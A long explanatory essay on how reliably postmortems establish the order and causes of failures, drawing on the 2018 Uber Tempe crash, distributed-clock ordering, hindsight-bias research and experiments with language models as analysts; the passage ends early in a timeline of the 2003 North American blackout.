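# How reliably incident postmortems reconstruct the order of failures

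## What a claim about the order of failures asserts

After a plane crash, a power cut or a failure at a software company, someone usually writes an account of what happened and why. Engineers call this a postmortem, and the term also covers the reports of official accident investigators. Nearly all postmortems describe a sequence in which one failure followed another and together they led to the damage. Readers use that sequence to decide what to repair and whom to hold responsible, so a mistake in it can lead them to repair the wrong thing or blame the wrong people.

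An account of the order of failures usually claims both that event A came before event B and that A helped cause B. Good records can often settle the claim about time, but the claim about cause needs something more, even when the records are excellent. One example is the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber rewrote or removed the features at issue before it resumed road tests that December, but the case is still useful because the car recorded its last seconds before the crash to a tenth of a second or better.

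### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The woman, whom Fortune (2018) named as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, died at the scene. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

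The system combined radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or, if unknown, "other", and then predicted its path. Investigators used a playback of the sensor data, obtained from Uber, to build the timeline condensed here.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; label: vehicle, not on the car's path |
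| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an object; label: other, predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Label changes to vehicle, predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still vehicle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label alternates several times between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Label changes to bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still bicycle, now predicted to travel along the next lane |
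| 1.5 | 43.8 | Label changes to other, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends; an alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off |
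| 0 | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | Operator brakes |

The changes of label did harm because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and to treat the object as newly arrived. It could not detect that something was moving steadily across the road if its tracking kept restarting. The software also made no allowance for people crossing where there was no crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

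The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily, so the software paused to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. After the pause, it braked hard only if braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

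Meanwhile, a camera inside the car filmed the operator. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before.

### Time order and causal order

Time order is the order in which events happened, while causal order describes which events contributed to which others. An event can contribute only to events that happen after it, but it does not necessarily contribute to all of them.

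The speed column shows how easily a reader can mistake order for cause. The car was doing 44.6 mph when the software labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, and a second later the car had started to slow down. The detection came first but had nothing to do with the slowdown. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had generated a plan to slow down because the car was approaching a junction where its planned route turned right. Someone with only the table to go on might well conclude that the software had slowed the car in response to a hazard.

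Time order alone can only rule out causal claims. For example, the operator looked up about 1 second before impact and the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so the alert cannot have made her look up.

An ordering hypothesis is a claim that one failure came before another and contributed to it. It may concern a single incident, such as the claim that in Tempe the changes of label came before the failure to predict the pedestrian's path and contributed to it. It may also concern a regular pattern. The NTSB relied on such a pattern when it cited research showing that people watch an automated system less carefully the more rarely it fails. It also pointed to two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida and California, where it had found the same inattention.

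The usual way to examine the causal part of such a hypothesis is the counterfactual test, which means judging whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If the pedestrian had not been on the road, the car would still have slowed for its right turn, so the detection fails the test as a cause of the slowdown.

The delay before braking is a harder case. Removing it alone would not have made the car brake hard, although it looks like a cause because it came just before the impact and Uber later abolished it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the collision already required harder braking than the software's limit allowed, and the software did not brake hard merely to soften a crash. Without the delay, by its own rules, it would have sounded the alert one second earlier and begun to slow the car gently. The car would have braked hard only if both the delay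 and the rule against braking hard to soften a crash had been removed. The answer to a counterfactual question therefore depends on what the person asking it holds fixed. Methods that draw an accident as a graph and ask the question about each link at least make this difficulty visible.

### What the data settled in Tempe

The data are strong evidence for the order of events in the last six seconds, and they contradict part of the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events to the driving system, and that neither of her phones had been in use. But the tablet's data show no action by her after she re-engaged the driving system, 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash. The streaming company's records show that a television show played continuously on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The camera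 inside the car recorded the direction of her gaze, but the phone was out of its view. Investigators therefore had to infer that she was watching the show, though the records are hard to explain any other way.

Even so, the published order changed between the first account and the last. In the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the labels run from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle, and Fortune repeated that order. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, lists "vehicle" first in its table but "other" first in its prose. The final report puts "vehicle" first. The most likely explanation is the difference between sensors. Radar produced the first label, "vehicle", 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar produced its first label, "other", at 5.2 seconds. Anyone who counts only the lidar labels gets the early version of the order, so a dispute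 about which label came first can turn out to be about what counts as a label.

Two more details changed between the preliminary and final accounts. The preliminary account placed the software's recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact, and the final one at 1.2. More seriously, the preliminary account described the system as "not designed to alert the operator", while the final timeline includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB had warned in the first paragraph of the preliminary account that it might correct what followed, but a reader who saw only that version would have had a sequence with one event missing.

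### What rests on engineering judgement

The investigators had to go beyond the timeline to establish causes. Their best evidence concerns the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which shut off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with that system active, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down could be enough to avoid her, even if the car didn't stop, because it gave her more time to walk clear.

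Volvo had an interest in that answer, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. However, Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, ran a physical test. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together, the two results are fairly strong evidence that switching off the factory system contributed to the death.

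Uber ran the circumstances of the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this newer version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is good evidence that the old software contributed to the crash. It does not identify the discarded positions, or any other feature, as the one that mattered, because the two versions differed in several ways. The newer one kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and handled emergencies differently. The NTSB noted that it contained other changes too.

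No one can replay the crash with an attentive operator, so the NTSB reasoned from the geometry of the road. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the road straightened and she came within the area a driver normally scans. Braking tests at the site showed that the car could have stopped short of her if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice and respond, and would "likely" have avoided the crash or lessened it. The arithmetic is sound enough, but the assumption about where an attentive person looks is an expert judgement drawn from studies of other drivers on other roads.

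Uber's decisions as a company came earlier still, and the car's data don't record them. Uber went from two people in each test car to one, a change that can be dated only to September and October 2017. Its engineers chose the braking delay. Its supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that faced the operators, and this neglect can't be placed at a single point in time. Such matters still make up much of the NTSB's finding. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

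That last phrase is also an ordering hypothesis. It rests on interviews, company documents and comparison with accepted safety practice, and no clock could confirm it. One telling piece of evidence is that when Uber did examine video, between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule on phones. The agency was more careful about the second operator. It concluded that removing that person took away a safeguard and raised the demands on the remaining operator, but it did not say that a second person would have prevented the crash. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, writing that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". He may be right, but he wrote this 20 months after the crash, and his judgement may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable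 after learning it.

### When the records come from several machines

In the Tempe crash, the software planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay inside the system, the NTSB could not establish whether the car had begun to carry out the plan before she took the wheel. The order makes little difference in this case, but when a failure spreads across hundreds of computers, as in many outages, similar uncertainty can affect which fault an investigator takes to be the first.

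In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, set out how far one can order events without trusting any clock. He treated a system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that communicate only by sending messages. His relation, now usually called happens-before, is the smallest one that meets three conditions:

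1. If two events belong to the same process and A comes earlier in its sequence, then A happens before B.
2. If A is the sending of a message and B is the receipt of that message, then A happens before B.
3. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C.

Two events are "concurrent" if neither happens before the other, meaning that no chain of steps and messages leads from one to the other. Neither could then have affected the other through the system, even if they occurred at different times. Happens-before is thus a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. If A happens before B, A could have affected B but did not necessarily do so.

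Lamport showed that events can always be put into a single list by numbering them with counters and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. He also pointed out that the list is not unique, because different counters that obey the rules give different lists. Only the partial order is determined by the events themselves. Similarly, when an investigator merges the logs of forty servers and sorts them by time, some neighbouring lines may be in no established order.

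Real clocks can order some of the pairs of events that messages leave open, if we know how wrong the clocks may be. If a recorded time can differ from the true time by at most e, an event stamped t took place between t − e and t + e. When another machine stamps a second event later, we can be certain it came second only if the stamps differ by more than 2e, because only then is its earliest possible time later than the first event's latest possible time. Demirbas and Kulkarni give the same condition in *Beyond TrueTime*, where clock times order two events as long as their ranges of uncertainty do not overlap. They also note that this has an advantage over happens-before, because no message has to pass between the two events.

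Google's Spanner is a database spread over data centres around the world, with clocks set by GPS receivers and atomic clocks. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) reported in *Spanner* that the clock error was 4 milliseconds most of the time. Suppose three servers with that error are involved in an outage. A database server logs a disk error at 100 milliseconds past the second, a payment server logs a timeout at 106, and a web server logs a failed request at 112. With e = 4, two stamps must differ by more than 8 milliseconds to establish which event came first.

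- Disk error and timeout differ by 6. The disk error occurred between 96 and 104, the timeout between 102 and 110, so the timeout may have come first.
- Timeout and failed request also differ by 6, and either may have come first.
- Disk error and failed request differ by 12. The failed request occurred at 108 or later and the disk error at 104 or earlier, so the disk error came first.

Three of the six conceivable orders of the three events remain possible. Now suppose that the payment server's log also shows that the server received an error message before it recorded the timeout, and that the database sent this message after the disk error. The happens-before relation then places the disk error ahead of the timeout, whatever the clocks read, which leaves two possible orders. The order of the failed request and the timeout is still undetermined.

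The result in this example depends on e. Spanner's machines checked their clocks against the reference clocks every 30 seconds and allowed for a drift of 200 microseconds per second in between, so the error climbed from about 1 millisecond to about 7 and then fell back. With an error of 7 milliseconds, stamps must differ by more than 14 milliseconds to establish an order, so they can't even show whether the disk error or the failed request came first. Many computers set their clocks over the network by the cheaper Network Time Protocol, for which Demirbas and Kulkarni gave an error of several tens of milliseconds. With an error that large, all three events could have happened in any order. Spanner avoids the problem by waiting until the uncertainty has passed before it lets anyone see a change to the data, but an investigator who arrives afterwards can't do this.

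The rule also applies to Tempe. The video of the operator and the software data came from separate recorders, but both can be timed from the impact, so e here is the error in placing each event relative to the impact. The operator's upward glance and the alert are about 0.8 seconds apart, so their order holds if e is below 0.4 seconds, which seems a safe assumption. The glance and the software's recognition of the emergency are only about 0.2 seconds apart, so e would have to be below 0.1 seconds, and the rounding in "about 1 second" probably introduces an error that large by itself.

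### What a trustworthy order needs

An account of the order of failures deserves trust when it rests on accurate times, complete records, unaltered records and a test of cause. For times to be accurate, they need a stated error e, which the rule above requires, and it must be clear what each timestamp marks. If a server waits five seconds for a reply before it logs a timeout, the timestamp marks the end of the wait, and the fault that prevented the reply may have occurred five seconds earlier.

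Complete records matter because one event can influence another through a channel that no machine logs. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may well put the second request first, because the call took place outside it. Control-room operators and on-call engineers often use the telephone during emergencies. Records can also be missing because a device was off, as in Tempe, where the module that logged the Volvo's own safety functions had recorded nothing about them.

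Whether records are unaltered depends partly on who held them. Uber supplied the data behind the Tempe timeline, and its chief of staff for self-driving sat in the investigators' three-person automation group, alongside a technical adviser from Volvo. The NTSB compared Uber's figures for the car's motion with those stored in Volvo's control modules and found them consistent, but that check covers only speed and movement. For the labels, the delay and the alert, which make up most of the timeline, the agency depended on Uber, the company it was investigating.

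Testing whether one failure caused another is the requirement that better logging cannot meet by itself. Someone has to change one thing, hold the rest fixed and find out whether the later failure still occurs, by rerunning the system if possible, or by explicit argument if not. Volvo's simulation came close to this for the emergency braking, but no one had a comparable simulation to run for the decision to put one person in the car instead of two.

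## Experiments on hindsight and the remembered order of events

When no one can rerun an accident, the causal part of a postmortem depends on the judgement of people who already know the outcome, and sometimes on the memories of witnesses. Psychologists have found in experiments that knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems and which earlier facts seem to matter. They have also found that people who believe A causes B sometimes report seeing A first when B came first.

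### How a known outcome changes judgement

The best-known experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome given the passage, and rated how relevant each fact in it had been.

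These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war, from groups of 20 students each:

| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made six such comparisons, each using four events and 80 to 100 students. Telling students an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 cases, by 10.8 percentage points on average, but only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome called it certain. Proportionally, the increase was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely, and major accidents usually seem unlikely before they happen.

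The relevance ratings matter even more for reconstructing the order of failures. One fact in the passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. Investigators make the same kind of rating when they decide, after an accident, which events belong in a timeline.

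The students were not obviously wrong, because someone who learns that the British won has learned something about the two armies and may reasonably consider a British victory more likely than before. Fischhoff granted this, and his other experiments avoid most of the difficulty. In one, he told 80 more students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, which is not significantly less than the earlier 10.8. In another, he asked 94 students to estimate the answers that other students had given without knowing the outcome. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the probability others had given it by 8.7 points. An investigator who asks what an operator should have foreseen faces much the same task.

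People also misremember their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers in fields including medicine, auditing, sport and the law. Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database lists three under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a typical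 person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of those who don't. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no reliable effect. Two failed replications don't outweigh a large successful one and decades of related work, but the 0.60 figure comes from one study and doesn't show how far a particular investigator's judgement has moved.

### Judging a decision by its result

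Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias in that it means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. A reviewer might accept that no one could have predicted a crash but still call the driver reckless because someone died, even though they would have forgiven the same driving if nothing had happened. Calling the Tempe crash foreseeable because it occurred would be hindsight bias, whereas a reviewer who thought worse of the operator than of the 18 people Uber had caught breaking its phone rule, for the same conduct, would be showing outcome bias.

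The medical evidence on this comes from an American Society of Anesthesiologists project that began in 1985 and relied on expert reviewers. It studied closed malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong and whether poor care had contributed. Frederick Cheney, one of its leaders, explained in APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that the team had examined how biased the reviewers might be.

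In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 of the project's cases and wrote a second version of each, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse, and keeping everything else the same. They then had 112 practising anaesthetists judge whether the care had been appropriate. The anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent, so their expertise in this kind of work did not prevent the outcome from affecting their judgment.

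No one in this experiment was asked to put events in order. But reviewers are likely to include a step in the chain of causes if they have judged it substandard, and may leave it out if they have judged it acceptable. So when a bad outcome makes ordinary care look substandard, it can also add steps to the chain.

### When people see the cause first

The participants in these studies read about what had happened. Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado of University College London tested whether people who watch events directly get the order right. They published their first two experiments in 2013 as *Does the “Why” Tell Us the “When”?*, and Bechlivanidis describes them in full in *The Arrow of Time Through the Causal Lens* (2015).

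Participants played a puzzle game with moving shapes. Over seven rounds they learned that a red rectangle turned into a star when a green square hit a black platform, and that only a star could enter a purple box. Then they watched one showing of a short clip that broke these rules. The rectangle entered the box and became a star about 160 milliseconds later. The green square hit the platform about 200 milliseconds after that. Of the 31 people who had played the game, 32% correctly reported that the rectangle changed before the square hit the platform, compared with 63% of the 35 people who saw the clip without playing.

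Most of the untrained people also got some part of the sequence wrong, so the clip may have been hard to follow. In that case, people may have used the rules they had learned to fill in what they had missed. A larger experiment, with 163 people, showed the effect of training more clearly. One group learned that the collision caused the change, then saw the change happen about 165 milliseconds before the collision. None of the 40 people in this group reported the order they saw, and 38 gave exactly the order that the rule predicted. In a group that had learned a different cause for the change, 46% reported the same pair of events correctly.

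In *Time Reordered* (2016), Bechlivanidis and Lagnado replaced the game with something like a collision between billiard balls. Square A slides up to square B and stops beside it. Square C, further along, then starts to move, and B starts 350 milliseconds later. In an ordinary collision A would push B and B would push C, so here C moves too early. Of the 29 people who saw this once, 83% reported that B had moved before C. When the experimenters removed A, so that nothing suggested a chain of collisions, 83% of another 30 people gave the correct order, although B and C moved as before.

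Bechlivanidis and Lagnado also tested whether people had simply not been looking at B. They showed the clip to 29 other people, then asked them to pick it out from a pair that also included a normal collision. Participants could play both clips as often as they liked, but only 38% chose the one they had seen. In a version where B never moved, 72% of another 29 people chose correctly, which suggests that people do notice what B does and rearrange the order of events afterwards.

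Bechlivanidis reports that two later experiments with learned rules failed to reproduce the reordering effect, the first of which used shapes that changed colour instead of colliding. This agrees with *Causal Context Presented in Subsequent Event Modifies the Perceived Timing*, in which moving objects produced reordering and colour changes did not, even though most participants could describe the causal link. Tecwyn, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2020), in *Causality influences children’s and adults’ experience of temporal order*, found the effect in a study of 813 children aged 4 to 10 and 178 adults, using the same kind of collision. In the three studies in *Human Vision Reconstructs Time to Satisfy Causal Constraints*, 607 people marked when each event occurred. They placed the supposed cause too early and the supposed effect too late, even with full attention and repeated viewing.

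The experiments give reason to doubt witnesses' accounts of the order of fast events. Suppose someone sees a car swerve and a tyre burst within a third of a second. If that person believes that burst tyres make cars swerve, their statement that the tyre burst first is weak evidence about the order. The witness's confidence adds little, since the people who got the order of the squares wrong were about as confident as those who got it right (averages of 79 and 74 out of 100, respectively). Finding more witnesses does not help much either. When 38 out of 40 people report the same false order, their agreement comes from a shared belief about causes, and an investigator could easily mistake it for corroboration.

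None of this shows that people reverse the order of events that were minutes apart. Over longer periods, there is evidence only of a milder distortion. *The influence of perceived causation on judgments of time*, a review of the research, reports that people judge the time between a cause and its effect to be shorter than it was, and that they may do so even for historical events. An engineer who believes that a software update caused an outage might therefore remember the two as closer together than they were. Because closeness in time makes a causal link seem more plausible, the mistaken memory would then strengthen the engineer's belief.

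### What hindsight can and cannot distort

A computer records the time of an event before anyone knows how the incident will end, so hindsight cannot change the timestamp. In the fatal crash in Tempe, the recorded time at which the radar detected the pedestrian would be the same if the car had missed her. Timestamps can still be wrong for other reasons, such as clock error.

The same protection covers anything people wrote or said at the time. If an engineer types "looks like the database" at 10:04, the message is good evidence of what the engineer thought then, even if the guess was wrong. The engineer's recollection a week later lacks that protection. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli (1999) in which people read an account of a date, and some of them learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered earlier details of the evening in ways that fitted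 the ending. Witnesses in an interview can misremember in the same way without lying, and those who have already heard the official explanation are especially likely to fit the details to it.

Even when every timestamp is correct, someone has to judge which log entries to include, perhaps twenty out of many thousands, and where the chain of events should begin. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest that knowing the outcome will affect these choices, so a timeline can mislead by omitting events even if every entry in it is accurate.

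People's judgment of how strongly events are linked is at least as vulnerable to hindsight as their memory of the order. Roese and Vohs report that the better an account works as a story, the more inevitable its ending seems. They also relay Robyn Dawes's argument that when people think about the future, they accept that many causes may lead to many results, but when they look back, they start from the one result that occurred and look for the few causes that led to it. This leaves chance out of the account. A postmortem is open to this error because it is commissioned to explain one result.

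### Dekker's case for the view from inside

In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002), Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, contrasted an "old view", in which human error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which it is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. On the new view, an investigator who finds an error still has to explain why the action made sense to the person at the time.

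Dekker's main example is an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report attributed a series of errors partly to the crew's haste. It cited a remark by the captain about keeping up speed in the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker objected that the evidence for haste came from more than half an hour of flying, that each remark had its own reasons, and that a good deal happened in between. He argued that the investigators settled on "hurry" first and then looked for signs of it, which made a complicated half-hour look like a simple sequence of events.

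The example is less clear than he suggests. In that four-second exchange the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down", which is direct evidence of haste at that moment. But it remains unproved that haste also explains the errors before and after the exchange.

Dekker also criticised investigators for listing what people could have done differently. "The crew could have refused the runway change" may be true, he wrote, but it doesn't explain why they accepted it. It also makes the past look like a series of wrong choices, when the people involved may not have noticed any choice at all. His objection doesn't rule out the counterfactual test, in which investigators consider whether the aircraft would still have crashed without the runway change. They use that test to judge whether the change contributed to the crash. A good postmortem also needs to explain why the crew agreed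 to the change, and the mistake Dekker identified is treating the result of the counterfactual test as that explanation.

He also distinguishes information that was available from information a person could actually have observed. After the crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the pilots they were turning left. The instruments were working and in view, but the crew had several tasks to do at once, and only someone who knew about the crash could pick out the turn as the thing to look at.

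Dekker therefore asked investigators to use the records to work out, moment by moment, what each person saw, knew and was trying to do. But the investigators already know the outcome, and Fischhoff's students mostly failed when they tried to recover the view of someone who did not. A commentary printed with the Fischhoff reprint applies this point to safety work. It argues that hindsight bias affects both reviewers who look for the causes of errors and those who try to understand the constraints people worked under. The second approach, which resembles Dekker's, requires reviewers to judge how noticeable a piece of information was, and people who know the outcome tend to overrate that. The commentary still argues that this approach is the better way to make systems safer.

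Investigators also risk being too ready to believe that an action was reasonable. Dekker wrote that the people involved "were likely doing what they were doing because they thought they were right". This is a fair starting point, but an investigator who assumes it can probably invent a sensible reason for almost any action. The Tempe operator's story about the tablet would have made her downward glance easy to understand, but the tablet's data contradicted it.

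Dekker's method is only as reliable as the records made at the time. An investigator can use a voice recording, a chat log or a list of the alerts on someone's screen to check a claim about what that person knew. Without such records, the investigator has to guess, already knowing how the incident ended. The resulting reconstruction may still be fairer than a list of missed chances, but it isn't better evidence.

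### Which remedies have worked

The simplest remedy is to tell people to disregard the outcome. In Fischhoff's experiments, this lowered the average error only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Roese and Vohs conclude from their review that hindsight bias shrinks when people have to consider alternative causal explanations for an outcome. This fits their account of the bias, in which a single neat explanation makes a result look inevitable. An investigation team could apply the finding by writing down at least one alternative order of events and stating which record would rule it out.

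There is also evidence that people who think more thoroughly about a question and their own answer at the time remember the answer better later, and so show less hindsight bias. A team that writes down the risks it expects before a launch can later check what it foresaw without relying on memory.

Bechlivanidis tested two ways to reduce errors in reporting the order of quick events. Letting people watch the clip repeatedly reduced the error, but most still reported the causal order. Telling them to attend to the order nearly eliminated the error, although he noted that this instruction might also weaken their belief in the causal link. The instruction comes too late to help someone who has already witnessed an accident and had no reason to watch for the order. It could help an analyst reviewing video, who can also step through the frames one at a time.

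If it were practical, hiding the outcome would be more effective than any of these methods, because reviewers can't be swayed by an outcome they don't know. Caplan's anaesthetists could have judged the care from case notes that left out the injury. An engineer who was not on duty could read the logs up to a few minutes before an outage and say which entries look alarming. If the engineer passes over an entry, it probably wasn't an "obvious" warning. The method doesn't work for famous accidents or in a small company where everyone already knows what happened.

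### Language models as analysts

A language model can read far more log entries than a person can. Experiments from the past few months have had mixed results on whether models share the human biases in hindsight and in remembering the order of events.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) adapted the hindsight test to language models, using 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Each model estimated how likely each outcome was. In a separate session, it was told that one of them had happened and asked to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings all rated the known outcome slightly less likely than before, whereas people tend to rate it more likely. Cautious estimates put the shifts at at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Without the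 instruction to ignore the outcome, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points and those of Flash at its higher setting by 0.9. The models may be overcorrecting when asked to ignore what they know. But the situations came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, and a two-line scenario is much simpler than an outage.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of legal responsibility with language models and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Those models are now old. The task was also closer to a postmortem than Jhang's, because it involved judging someone's conduct after harm had occurred.

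Nakayashiki's own experiment tests outcome bias in a setting that closely resembles an automated postmortem. Some AI agents write a "lesson" after each task and read it before the next one. He created 256 tasks, each with two interchangeable tools, one of which had a clearly better record over at least 180 runs. In one condition, an agent had picked the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model read the transcript and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model, given the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run.

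The models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given a lesson written from the chance failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. Results varied widely across the 11 models. The chance failure clearly influenced the later choices of six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the other five, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, any effect was below 10 percentage points. The error was about 4 points when the record stated that failures were independent of one another, and about 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool had just broken, so some of the switching was defensible.

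Changing the instructions reduced the share of wrong choices. The standard instructions, taken from a published agent system, ReasoningBank, use a separate prompt for failed runs that asks for recovery procedures, which implies that there is something to fix. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge first whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew, the share fell to 7.5%. A neutral prompt, used after both successes and failures and allowing the answer that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Because this prompt differed from the standard one in two ways, the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Many postmortem templates have a required field for corrective actions, which may also lead human writers to assume that something needs fixing.

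A model's skill at picking out important evidence can also mislead. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested how well ten models diagnosed patients. They were right 73.5% of the time when they could select evidence from the complete case, with the diagnosis withheld, but 33.1% of the time when they had to decide step by step what to find out next, with the same amount of evidence. The gap reflects the advantage of seeing more, rather than bias as such. But a model's success in quickly finding the decisive entry in the complete log of an outage is little evidence about whether the engineer on duty could have found it.

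Hiding the outcome is harder with models than with people, because a model's training data may include how an event ended even if the prompt leaves it out. *HindsightBench* (2026) proposes a test for this in decisions tied to a date, such as choosing investments as if it were September 2008, and applies it to 15 models. The problem can arise with well-known accidents but hardly arises with a company's own outage last week.

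AI models can also favor a familiar cause over the stated order of events, somewhat as Bechlivanidis and Lagnado's participants did. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, a trade-press report, describes models that read a short patient history involving a dry cough and an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug well known for causing dry coughs. Some attributed the cough to the drug even though the dates in the history ruled it out. Unlike a mistaken memory, this error is easy to catch, because a person or a simple program can check the dates to see whether the supposed cause came after its effect.

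## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Comparing timestamps is an easy way to rule out a false cause if the timestamps are right. After a large blackout, many are wrong because the records come from dozens of companies whose recorders may not keep the same time. The failures may be a fraction of a second apart, so even a small error can put them in the wrong order. Investigators have to correct the order before they can work out what caused what.

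On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The US and Canadian governments ordered a joint investigation the next day, and its main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The investigators gathered more than 10,000 files, from switch records to taped telephone calls, and had to put more than 800 events in order, most of which happened within six minutes.

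### From a silent alarm to a cascade

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. MISO, the regional grid coordinator, was also supposed to watch that network for dangers. In the timeline below, a line or generator "trips" when automatic equipment disconnects it.

| Time (Eastern Daylight) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's monitoring software gives an unusable result; while fixing it, an analyst turns off its automatic runs and forgets to turn them back on |
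| 13:31:34 | Eastlake 5, a generating unit near Cleveland, trips |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The server running the alarm software fails, then its backup |
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton line trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating |
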